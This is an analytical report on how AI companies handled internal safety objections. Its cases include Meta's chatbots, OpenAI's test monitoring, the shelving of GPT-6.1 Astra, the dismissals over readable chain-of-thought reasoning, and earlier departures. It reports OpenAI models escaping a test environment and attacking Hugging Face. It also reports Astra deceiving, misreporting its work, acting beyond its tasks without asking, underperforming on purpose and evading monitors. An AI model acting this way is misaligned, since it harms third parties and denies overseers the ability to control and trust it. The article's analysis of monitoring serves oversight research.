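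The judge wrote that Meta had "expressed exasperated surprise" in court that people weren't using its chatbots as intended, and found that the company should have expected such misuse. The messages from Meta's safety staff fit that finding. But in the ruling's paragraphs on chatbots, the judge didn't discuss those messages or say who overruled whom, so the state's account of Zuckerberg's role is still an allegation.

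### A warning about monitoring

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment, reached the internet and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Two months later, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times that two employees had warned top executives months before the attack (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*).

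According to the full article, which DT Next carried, the employees wrote in emails that OpenAI wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

According to the article, executives replied to them and gave a reason, so the objection was overruled rather than suppressed. The headline nevertheless says OpenAI ignored them. The article doesn't name the executives who replied. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved.

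An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that the company had slowed some development and was strengthening the security of its tests, but needed to move faster. He doesn't dispute the emails in his quoted reply.

If OpenAI had followed the employees' advice on monitoring, it might have cut the July attack short without preventing the escape, because monitoring can raise an alarm but doesn't by itself keep a model inside its test environment. In September, another model got past OpenAI's new safeguards and reached the internet. The evidence that the employees' complaint was justified is stronger, because OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. Missing them would have been a failure of monitoring even if nobody had attacked Hugging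 Face.

Outside researchers met resistance even when they had proof, though proof might have helped the employees. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Researchers at a nonprofit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose users' private chats on a compromised device. Their report made no progress until one of them contacted Stuckey and some friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw.

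Weak evidence therefore wasn't the only reason warnings were handled slowly. The outsiders' request was also easier to meet, since OpenAI could repair the particular flaws they wanted fixed without delaying a launch, whereas more monitoring during tests could have delayed one.

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) quoted experts who thought the models might have crossed a danger level at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI it might have broken the law. That same week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company announced it was delaying the release of Astra while it worked on its security.

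### When OpenAI held a model back

In the clearest case of caution just before a launch, OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, having planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

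By cancelling the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI held back a model that was less likely to give up when a task became hard, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes. OpenAI announced the cancellation just before its annual developer conference, on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that the company would keep the underlying model and train it further for later releases.

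It isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI disagreed with the decision. NDTV Profit and DT Next both report that researchers raised concerns, but the researchers may just have been reporting bad test results, which is their job. Neither outlet quotes anyone who wanted to release the model, and Jain explained the decision without saying who made it. A capabilities team may have argued for an October release and lost, or everyone may have read the results and agreed. If everyone agreed, the case suggests that OpenAI acts on bad test results, but it is little evidence of how the company treats people who object.

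The decision fits the launch rules OpenAI adopted in 2025 after the sycophantic update, when it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But OpenAI was also under other pressure to wait. It had paused its most advanced training after another breach, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Whatever its rules required, a release that autumn would have put OpenAI's reputation and legal position at risk.

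Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an older case in which staff disagreed and OpenAI eventually took the more cautious course. In 2020, one of its customers was Replika, an app that lets people create chatbot friends, and many users had fallen in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about the risk in memos and on Slack. Some, like Krueger, thought Replika's use of the model was dangerous, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

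Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say who decided, or whether the objections led to the split with Replika. OpenAI was only losing a customer, so it had less at stake than in a major launch. By late 2025, it was planning to relax the ban and allow erotic conversations for adults.

### What the decisions had in common

| Case | Who objected | On what evidence | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
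| GPT‑4o, 2024 | Members of the safety team and other staff | Too little time for the tests | OpenAI's leaders | Release, and a promise of more time |
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Expert testers | A feeling that the model was off | Not named | Release, withdrawal within days, new launch rules |
| Meta's chatbots, 2024 | Heads of safety and policy | Moral judgment and a forecast of backlash | Zuckerberg, according to other people's messages | Release, with limits added later |
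| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two employees | Gaps in monitoring | Unnamed executives | Tests went on, and models attacked Hugging Face |
| GPT‑6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers, who may only have reported results | Worse test results than the previous model | Not named | OpenAI shelved the release |

GPT‑6.1 Astra is the only case in the table where the concern rested on a measured decline, and the only one where the company held the model back. This fits what ethics staff at other companies told interviewers about the demand for hard numbers. But Astra also followed a summer of public incidents, which could explain OpenAI's caution equally well. Five cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

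The burden of proof also differed. At Meta and in the earlier OpenAI cases, work went ahead unless an objector gave a good enough reason to stop it. GPT‑6.1 Astra had to meet a standard before OpenAI would release it, so objectors didn't have to prove that it would hurt someone. In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, so the same results might not have stopped the launch of a similar model then.

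Most of these objections seem to have reached someone with the power to act on them. Suppressed objections are less likely to leave an email or meeting summary for a reporter or court to find, so these cases don't show that they are rare.

### Why the record favours warnings that came true

The cases also come disproportionately from launches that went wrong, which can make companies seem less willing to listen, and objectors more often right, than they are. Suppose safety staff object to 40 launches over several years, of which 10 would cause a serious incident and 30 would do no harm. The executives can't tell which objections are right, and they accept half of each kind. Five launches then cause incidents, and a record drawn only from those five would show that the objectors were right every time and overruled every time.

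| | Release would cause an incident | Release would do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Executives accept the objection | 5 delays, no incidents | 15 delays, no incidents |
| Executives reject the objection | 5 incidents | 15 uneventful launches |

The executives accept half of all the objections, and three-quarters of the objections are mistaken. The public knows of only five, all correct and all rejected, because journalists investigate the five incidents and find each time that somebody had warned the company.

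Suppose executives accepted 90% of the objections and only one incident followed. Journalists would still find a correct warning that the company had rejected, just as they would if it had accepted fewer. We therefore learn almost nothing about how often a company listens from the fact that every warning in the news was correct and ignored. The number of incidents is more informative, but only if we also know how many objections there were and how dangerous the models were.

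The company can also draw the wrong lesson. In the five cases where a delay prevented an incident, staff repair the model, release it later and see nothing go wrong. They also see nothing go wrong in the 15 cases where the delay was unnecessary. Tomas, the launch manager, and Ines, the safety tester, could each generalise from the half of the cases that supports their view. Tomas might look back on the 20 delays and conclude that the testers had never been right, while Ines might remember only the five incidents that occurred and conclude that nobody ever listens.

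Hindsight also makes some warnings look more impressive than they were. Staff at a large company raise many concerns, and after an incident, people search for the one that fits. Suppose staff raised 30 concerns in the past year, and each had a 5% chance of resembling the incident by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A reporter would then probably find a warning even if nobody had foreseen the incident.

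A specific warning is much less likely to match a later fault by luck. The emails about monitoring were specific about the models (the newest), the activity (testing) and what was missing (adequate monitoring). The testers' feeling in April 2025 that the update was slightly off could have matched almost any fault. The testers deserve much more credit if they were already discussing sycophancy by name in their Slack channel.

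An executive can also reject a correct warning for good reasons. Suppose that better monitoring would delay a launch by two weeks, and that the executive sees a 2% chance of an incident that would set the company back 20 weeks. The expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 weeks, which is less than the two-week delay, so refusing makes sense even if the incident later happens. The decision could still be wrong if the 2% estimate was unreasonable or the executive ignored the harm to other companies, such as Hugging Face. The executives who answered the emails gave the release schedule as their reason. The New York Times article doesn't report whether they had estimated the risk.

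The successes made public are also unusual. OpenAI had good reason to publicise its decision on GPT‑6.1 Astra, since the decision showed caution while politicians were investigating the company. Smaller successes, such as a filter added a week before launch at a tester's request, rarely interest anyone outside the company.

Court documents avoid some of these problems. Meta's staff wrote their messages in early 2024, before anyone knew how the chatbots would turn out, so hindsight can't have influenced them. But the state chose which messages to put in its filing, and it was looking for warnings that Meta had rejected. If Sinha or Davis had won other arguments that winter, the attorney general would have had little reason to include the messages that showed it.

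## What happened in OpenAI's dispute over reasoning that people cannot read?

In 2026 some of OpenAI's safety researchers raised the question of whether AI companies should design models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This question comes up earlier in development than arguments about a launch, which start when the model is nearly finished. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three said this was a pretext.

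### What safety staff learn from a chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. Training rewards the final answer but doesn't score the chain of thought, so it puts more pressure on the model to keep signs of cheating out of its answer than out of its chain of thought.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by about 40 researchers, called readable reasoning an opportunity for safety work. A second program can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. Korbak and Balesni led the paper before they joined OpenAI. Their co-authors included Wang and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

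A model's actions alone reveal much less than its chain of thought. A model that deletes a file may have made a mistake or may be hiding evidence, and the deletion looks the same either way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only actions and final answers worked far worse than reading the chain of thought, and that longer chains were easier to monitor.

Developers can spoil this evidence by training models to write more acceptable reasoning. A model punished whenever it wrote about cheating might stop writing about it and go on cheating. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, therefore advises against training models to make their reasoning "look nice". In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company hid the reasoning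 of its first such model from users mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up.

Companies also rely on readable reasoning when they argue that a model is safe to use. A contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, considered one argument the most important in companies' risk reports: that today's models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching them. That holds largely because the models still need to work out the details in writing. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.)

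### Why a company might give some of it up

In a standard model, each piece of text passes once through a stack of layers that each do some calculation. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the stack has layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and start again from there. A technique called recurrent depth sends the output of some layers back through the same layers several times before the model writes anything.

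Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which does one step, and a problem takes 1,000 steps in sequence. The model needs ten passes and has to write something after each of the first nine. If 50 of the layers run ten times each, one pass contains 50 + 500 = 550 steps, so two passes are enough. A monitor could then see as few as one intermediate result instead of nine. Real models usually write far more than the minimum, but a model that was concealing its reasoning could write only the minimum.

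Capabilities teams have good reasons, unrelated to concealment, to want models whose reasoning people cannot read. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that studies have found such models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, rivals also find it harder to copy the model by training their own on that reasoning.

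The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else being equal, to prefer designs that have to write out long sequences of thought until other methods offer similar insight. That condition fails if a competitor's model is cheaper to run. In a simple example, two companies each choose between a readable design and an opaque one. If only one adopts the opaque design, it takes 3 units of payoff from its rival. Each adoption also makes a serious accident more likely, which lowers each company's payoff by 2 units.

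| The company's result | Rival stays readable | Rival adopts the opaque design |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays readable | 0 | −5 |
| Company adopts the opaque design | 1 | −4 |

The company gains 1 by adopting the opaque design, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both adopt it and each ends up at −4 instead of 0. An agreement not to adopt it would help both, if each could check that the other was keeping it. A company that put the harm from each adoption above 3 would keep the readable design even without an agreement, so the outcome also depends on how dangerous people think an accident would be.

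To check an agreement to keep reasoning readable, someone outside the company has to learn something about its models' designs. This is difficult because companies guard those designs especially closely and a rule forbids revealing them.

### The proposal inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer and write down fewer steps. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI messaging channel with about two dozen staff, including Pachocki.

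By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. They argued that companies should agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni said he sent it to colleagues and raised it with one senior executive and one member of OpenAI's board. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

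By Balesni's account, the decision-makers had heard the proposal, and the disagreement was open. It isn't public whether they rejected it, accepted part of it or left it unanswered.

Even people who want to keep reasoning readable disagree about whether to ban particular designs. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one contributor preferred a rule based on results. Companies could use a model internally only if testers, after doing their best to help it, could not get it to carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it. A company could choose any design as long as its monitoring could still catch such sabotage.

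Another contributor wanted companies to rule out the design as well, because "it is hard to win a fight when the model is trained". By then many people have worked hard on the model and want to use it, and they can argue over whether the testers pushed it too far or not far enough. Restarting training would be enormously expensive, so this contributor expected half-measures, such as a little extra training to patch the problem. Tests also cover only misbehaviour that testers know to look for, whereas a chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour nobody expected.

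One reply was that it's even harder to stop a design before anyone has evidence against it. Once tests show that the design makes models harder to monitor, the company can leave it out of the next model. This reply is strong if tests can isolate the design's effect, but people couldn't agree on that effect in Astra's case.

The contributor who wanted to rule out the design agreed that evidence would help, but doubted it would come in time. Suppose the share of its reasoning that a model can do without writing it down rises by 2 percentage points per generation under the old design and by 6 under the new one. The first model with the new design would be only 4 points worse than with the old one, which could be mistaken for noise. After four generations the difference would be 16 points, but by then the company would have built its tools and plans around the new design.

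### What the public learned about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth. Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said in it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts* that he didn't know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor, but that OpenAI could destroy monitoring by taking the technique further. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were also more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself.

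Pachocki answered the next day. "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting," he wrote, as quoted in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). He didn't deny that Astra used recurrent depth. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. A small website, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Clarifies Model Opacity Concerns and Computation Depth*, reported that Pachocki said Astra's calculations are less than twice as deep as those of GPT‑4, a model from 2023. If that report is right, the increase is much smaller than the more than fivefold one in the example of 100 layers.

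Even so, OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to the *Safety overview* (2026) the company published with the model on 3 September. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The testers found no sign that it could hide encoded reasoning in innocent-looking text, so they thought the danger was probably greatest for tasks that need little reasoning.

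*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay, quotes further results from OpenAI's full safety report. One test measured how well models could control what they wrote in their chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for an earlier model. OpenAI warned that if future models declined as much, it would soon have significantly less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

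OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags can fall because a model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. If two models each misbehave 100 times and the monitor catches 90 cases from one and 45 from the other, the second appears to misbehave half as often. The essay makes a version of this objection. OpenAI answers that its working monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and Korbak, one of the researchers it later dismissed, agreed at the time that those monitors still worked reliably.

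Korbak also accepted the company's explanation for the decline. At the launch he wrote that OpenAI's researchers believed it came from "a jump in intelligence" rather than from the new design or from pressure on the chain of thought during training. More capable models can do more without writing. The essay questioned whether this fully explained the decline, which was larger than past trends suggested. It also noted that OpenAI had reported in March that more reinforcement learning made chains of thought harder for a model to control, yet Astra's control increased during training. These reasons for suspicion don't show that recurrent depth caused the decline. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

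### Where the two sides differed

In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki raised concerns much like those of his critics. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other software, some of which developers have to correct. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hoped that monitors that examine a model's internal calculations would make up for some of the loss, and expected doubts about monitoring to slow AI progress more and more. He also thought no company had solved these problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

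At least in public, Pachocki and the dissenters both wanted reasoning to stay readable, but they seem to have differed over how to achieve that. Balesni's proposal would have ruled out certain designs before anyone had spent money on them. OpenAI instead used recurrent depth in moderation, tested the result and released a model that it had found harder to monitor. Both approaches are compatible with caring a great deal about readable reasoning, but OpenAI's leaves the company free to trade some readability for performance, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

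The other difference was over how much outsiders should see. On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested a compromise short of a ban. Companies would publish how many steps in a row their models, including internal prototypes, can take without writing anything, a measure Redwood took from Google DeepMind. They would also let outside experts check the figures and run their own tests. Redwood suggested that outsiders might not need to see the designs. They could instead interview employees, who would need a way to report false figures to them.

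Such a check would require a company to reveal less than an inspection would, but it works only if employees who know the design feel able to talk to the checkers.

### METR's access and the search for a leak

During the argument over designs, OpenAI was also investigating its models' July attack on Hugging Face. Its researchers reconstructed the attack largely by reading the models' chains of thought. OpenAI also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conduct an inquiry, and made Korbak the technical contact.

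OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. The company allowed a limited inquiry. In a letter to chief executive Sam Altman about the attack, US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms and provided data on only one week. Korbak's objection reached people who could act on it, but they don't seem to have given him all he wanted.

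METR hired Greenblatt, who had drafted the public proposal against opaque designs, as a contractor to help analyse the records. This put him in regular contact with Korbak through OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

A few weeks after The Information's report on Astra, OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some other employees. According to Hindustan Times, they asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

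### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI first said publicly that three unnamed people had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's board members and safety committees. The next day, in a reply printed by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said their investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They also said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

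The researchers gave their individual explanations in posts and interviews. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's post, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes Balesni's. OpenAI's responses on particular points have come mostly through a spokeswoman.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
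|---|---|---|
| General reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The reasons were pretexts, and nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| Korbak | No detailed explanation in public | A manager told him it was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Balesni | No detailed explanation in public | A manager told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking |
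| Wang | The access to an executive's email was not itself the problem | OpenAI blamed that access; she had asked the company to remove it, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Signal | Staff did not have approval to use it, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| The leak about Astra | Investigators suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni | All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company; Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters |
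| Safety concerns | They played no part | They were the real reason |

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, and that some staff used Signal. Several posts and the letter also show that the three had openly criticised the company or the industry. Wang signed a petition to slow AI development, and Balesni wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

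Each researcher's account of OpenAI's reasons is their own report of conversations, so it is hard to check. The company's claim of a further breach is equally hard to check, because it has published neither the policies nor what anyone did to break them. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR in that statement. But it told the broadcaster NPR, KJZZ's source, that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of it.

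An employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to describe a former employee's misconduct in public, so OpenAI's public silence isn't evidence that there was no misconduct. If the employees are right that OpenAI has told them nothing more, it has less excuse for that. Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

All three were outspoken about safety, but there may be an innocent explanation. OpenAI was investigating contacts with a prominent safety researcher, and the people who talk to such a researcher mostly share his concerns. If nine in ten of them do, three picked at random will all be critics about 73% of the time (0.9³). If OpenAI had picked three employees at random from its whole staff, and one in ten were an open critic, the chance that all three would be critics is one in 1,000 (0.1³). The one-in-ten figure is based on Wang's guess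 that roughly 8% to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies had signed the petition. Wang's own case fits the innocent explanation less well, because she says the reason she was given involved an email inbox.

OpenAI could also have found real violations and punished them more harshly because critics had committed them. Then the company's statement about policies and the researchers' complaint about their treatment would both be partly right. The claim of a pretext would be much stronger if some of the other employees whom security staff questioned had used disappearing messages with outsiders, but had criticised the company less and kept their jobs. It would be weaker if OpenAI had dismissed uncritical staff for similar conduct. There is not enough public information to make either comparison.

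OpenAI's tolerance of criticism before September counts somewhat in its favour. It had put Korbak, a vocal critic, in charge of technical contact with METR, and had let him and the others complain in public. But the three were working on the design of OpenAI's models and on what outsiders could learn about its agents, the two things the company had most reason to keep private. A company can accept general criticism and still react strongly when a critic's work begins to affect what others find out.

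In Korbak's case, "handling information" and "raising safety concerns" are hard to separate. He was concerned that outsiders saw too little, and his job was to share information with them. If he shared too much with METR, he broke a rule while acting on that concern. Whether he did depends on what he shared and what the rule allowed.

### Were colleagues afraid to speak?

The three wrote in their letter that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak told the Journal that they were hearing from colleagues who now feared talking to outsiders and raising safety concerns. The newsletter writer Zvi also quotes Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who expected the dismissals to discourage dissent.

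All of this testimony is either second-hand or a prediction. It comes from people who had just lost their jobs or had already left, and none of them said how many colleagues were afraid. OpenAI's research leaders replied that staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms. The leaders also have an interest in believing their own account, and frightened employees are probably less likely to speak openly to managers than to anyone else.

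Zvi observed that current OpenAI staff hadn't commented on the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but so would agreeing with the company, not knowing who was right, or following the usual advice not to discuss a colleague's dismissal. The best sign of fear would be a change in behavior. OpenAI could count how often its researchers contacted outside evaluators or objected in internal channels before and after the dismissals, but no such figures are public.

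There is still good reason to expect some effect, because staff didn't know which acts had led to the dismissals. Suppose a researcher has ten kinds of contact with outside evaluators, and a rule makes two of them grounds for dismissal. Each contact is worth 25 to her, and her job is worth 200. If she knows the rule, she avoids only those two kinds. If she doesn't know which two are forbidden, each contact carries a 20% chance of dismissal, an expected loss of 40, which is more than the contact is worth, so she avoids all ten. A vague rule can therefore stop people from discussing matters the company never meant to restrict.

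The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A clear rule would reduce this kind of fear more than a general assurance that the company welcomes debate. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep its promise of outside assessors, preserve monitorability and support open discussion with other safety researchers. In November it gave four outside organisations some access, so the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissal to end such work has not generally come true.

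Any fear may also be narrower than Korbak suggested. Judging by the reasons he and Balesni say they were given, a cautious employee would learn to avoid Signal and outside researchers, but might still argue with Pachocki in an internal channel. However, an employee who wants companies to agree on readable designs eventually has to talk to people at other organisations.

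## When does a private disagreement become public?

OpenAI had already dismissed Balesni by the time newspapers described his proposal to rule out unreadable designs. Most disagreements at AI companies never become public. Those that do usually become public because someone resigns and gives reasons, signs a joint letter, leaks a document or contests a dismissal, or because a court makes the company hand over its records.

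| Route | What it costs the person | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation with a statement | Salary, shares not yet handed over, and any say in later decisions | What the person believes now, but seldom what they told whom at the time |
| Joint letter | Little if the employer approves, perhaps a career if it doesn't | How many people will sign one text, which may be milder than what they think |
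| Leak | Nothing, unless the company finds the source | A real document or fact, but only the part the leaker wanted to show |
| Contested dismissal | The job, and often a reputation | That the two sides clashed, but seldom which act led to the dismissal |
| Court case | Time, legal fees and exposure, sometimes for people who never chose to speak | What staff wrote at the time, though lawyers choose which messages to show |

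A leak can also harm people who had nothing to do with it. OpenAI questioned employees about the report on Astra's design, and at most a few of them could have been the source.

### Leaving OpenAI and Google, 2020–21

Some people who leave over a disagreement say almost nothing about it at the time. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving, and wished him and a handful of colleagues well with a planned project that would involve more research and fewer products. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, and Global News describes them as a breakaway group who pledged to make safety more central to their work. Outsiders could guess that the two sides had disagreed, but Amodei gave his fullest explanations years later. In a 2024 interview he said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust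 and pursue your own.

Timnit Gebru's exit from Google that December was much more public. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and academics on the dangers of large language models. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions and wrote that if Google refused them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standard for publication.

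More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had searched her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had taken confidential documents out of its systems.

Outsiders could judge part of this dispute themselves, because the paper came out the following month and anyone could check whether it ignored relevant work. They have had much less evidence about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, because neither the policies nor the alleged breaches are public.

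### How far was Sam Altman's removal about safety?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned five days later, after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened in a signed letter to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

Many people saw the affair as a fight between those who wanted to slow down and those who wanted to speed up, and there is some evidence for that. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, Altman seemed to be trying to get round safety processes to save time. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told three board members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger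 on the button for AGI", meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The board had also found that Altman had not been open about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases.

But Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI agreed, and blamed a breakdown of trust. In 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

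These accounts are consistent if the directors felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about several subjects, including safety. A board in that position can't oversee safety reviews, whether or not it wants to slow anything down. So the dispute mattered for safety, but it wasn't a case of safety staff objecting to a model.

Three of the four directors who removed Altman lost their seats over the decision. The four had explained it so briefly that staff had little reason to side with them. Outsiders learned most of the details from reporters and the lawsuit, long after anyone could act on them.

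### OpenAI in the spring of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said he had leaked information. In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document of safety ideas, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. He had also sent some board members a memo criticising OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign governments. He said the company told him it had dismissed him, rather than giving him a warning, because of this memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

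Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned in May. Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership, so its leaders had heard his objections and overruled him. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes his complaint that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for research. Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, answered that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They didn't address the complaint about computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and said other teams would take over its work.

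The argument over computing power went back to July 2023, when OpenAI promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received it. Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had already secured, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI had 100 units when it made the promise and 400 two years later, the team's 20 units would by then be only 5% of the total, even if it could use them all at once. Researchers who expected 20% of the growing total could have felt cheated by managers who meant 20% of the original amount. But that misunderstanding wouldn't explain why the team, even with this promise, sometimes struggled to get its research done at all.

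The same week, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay. The terms also barred employees from disclosing that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

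Within days, Altman apologised, said he had not known about the clause, and added that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

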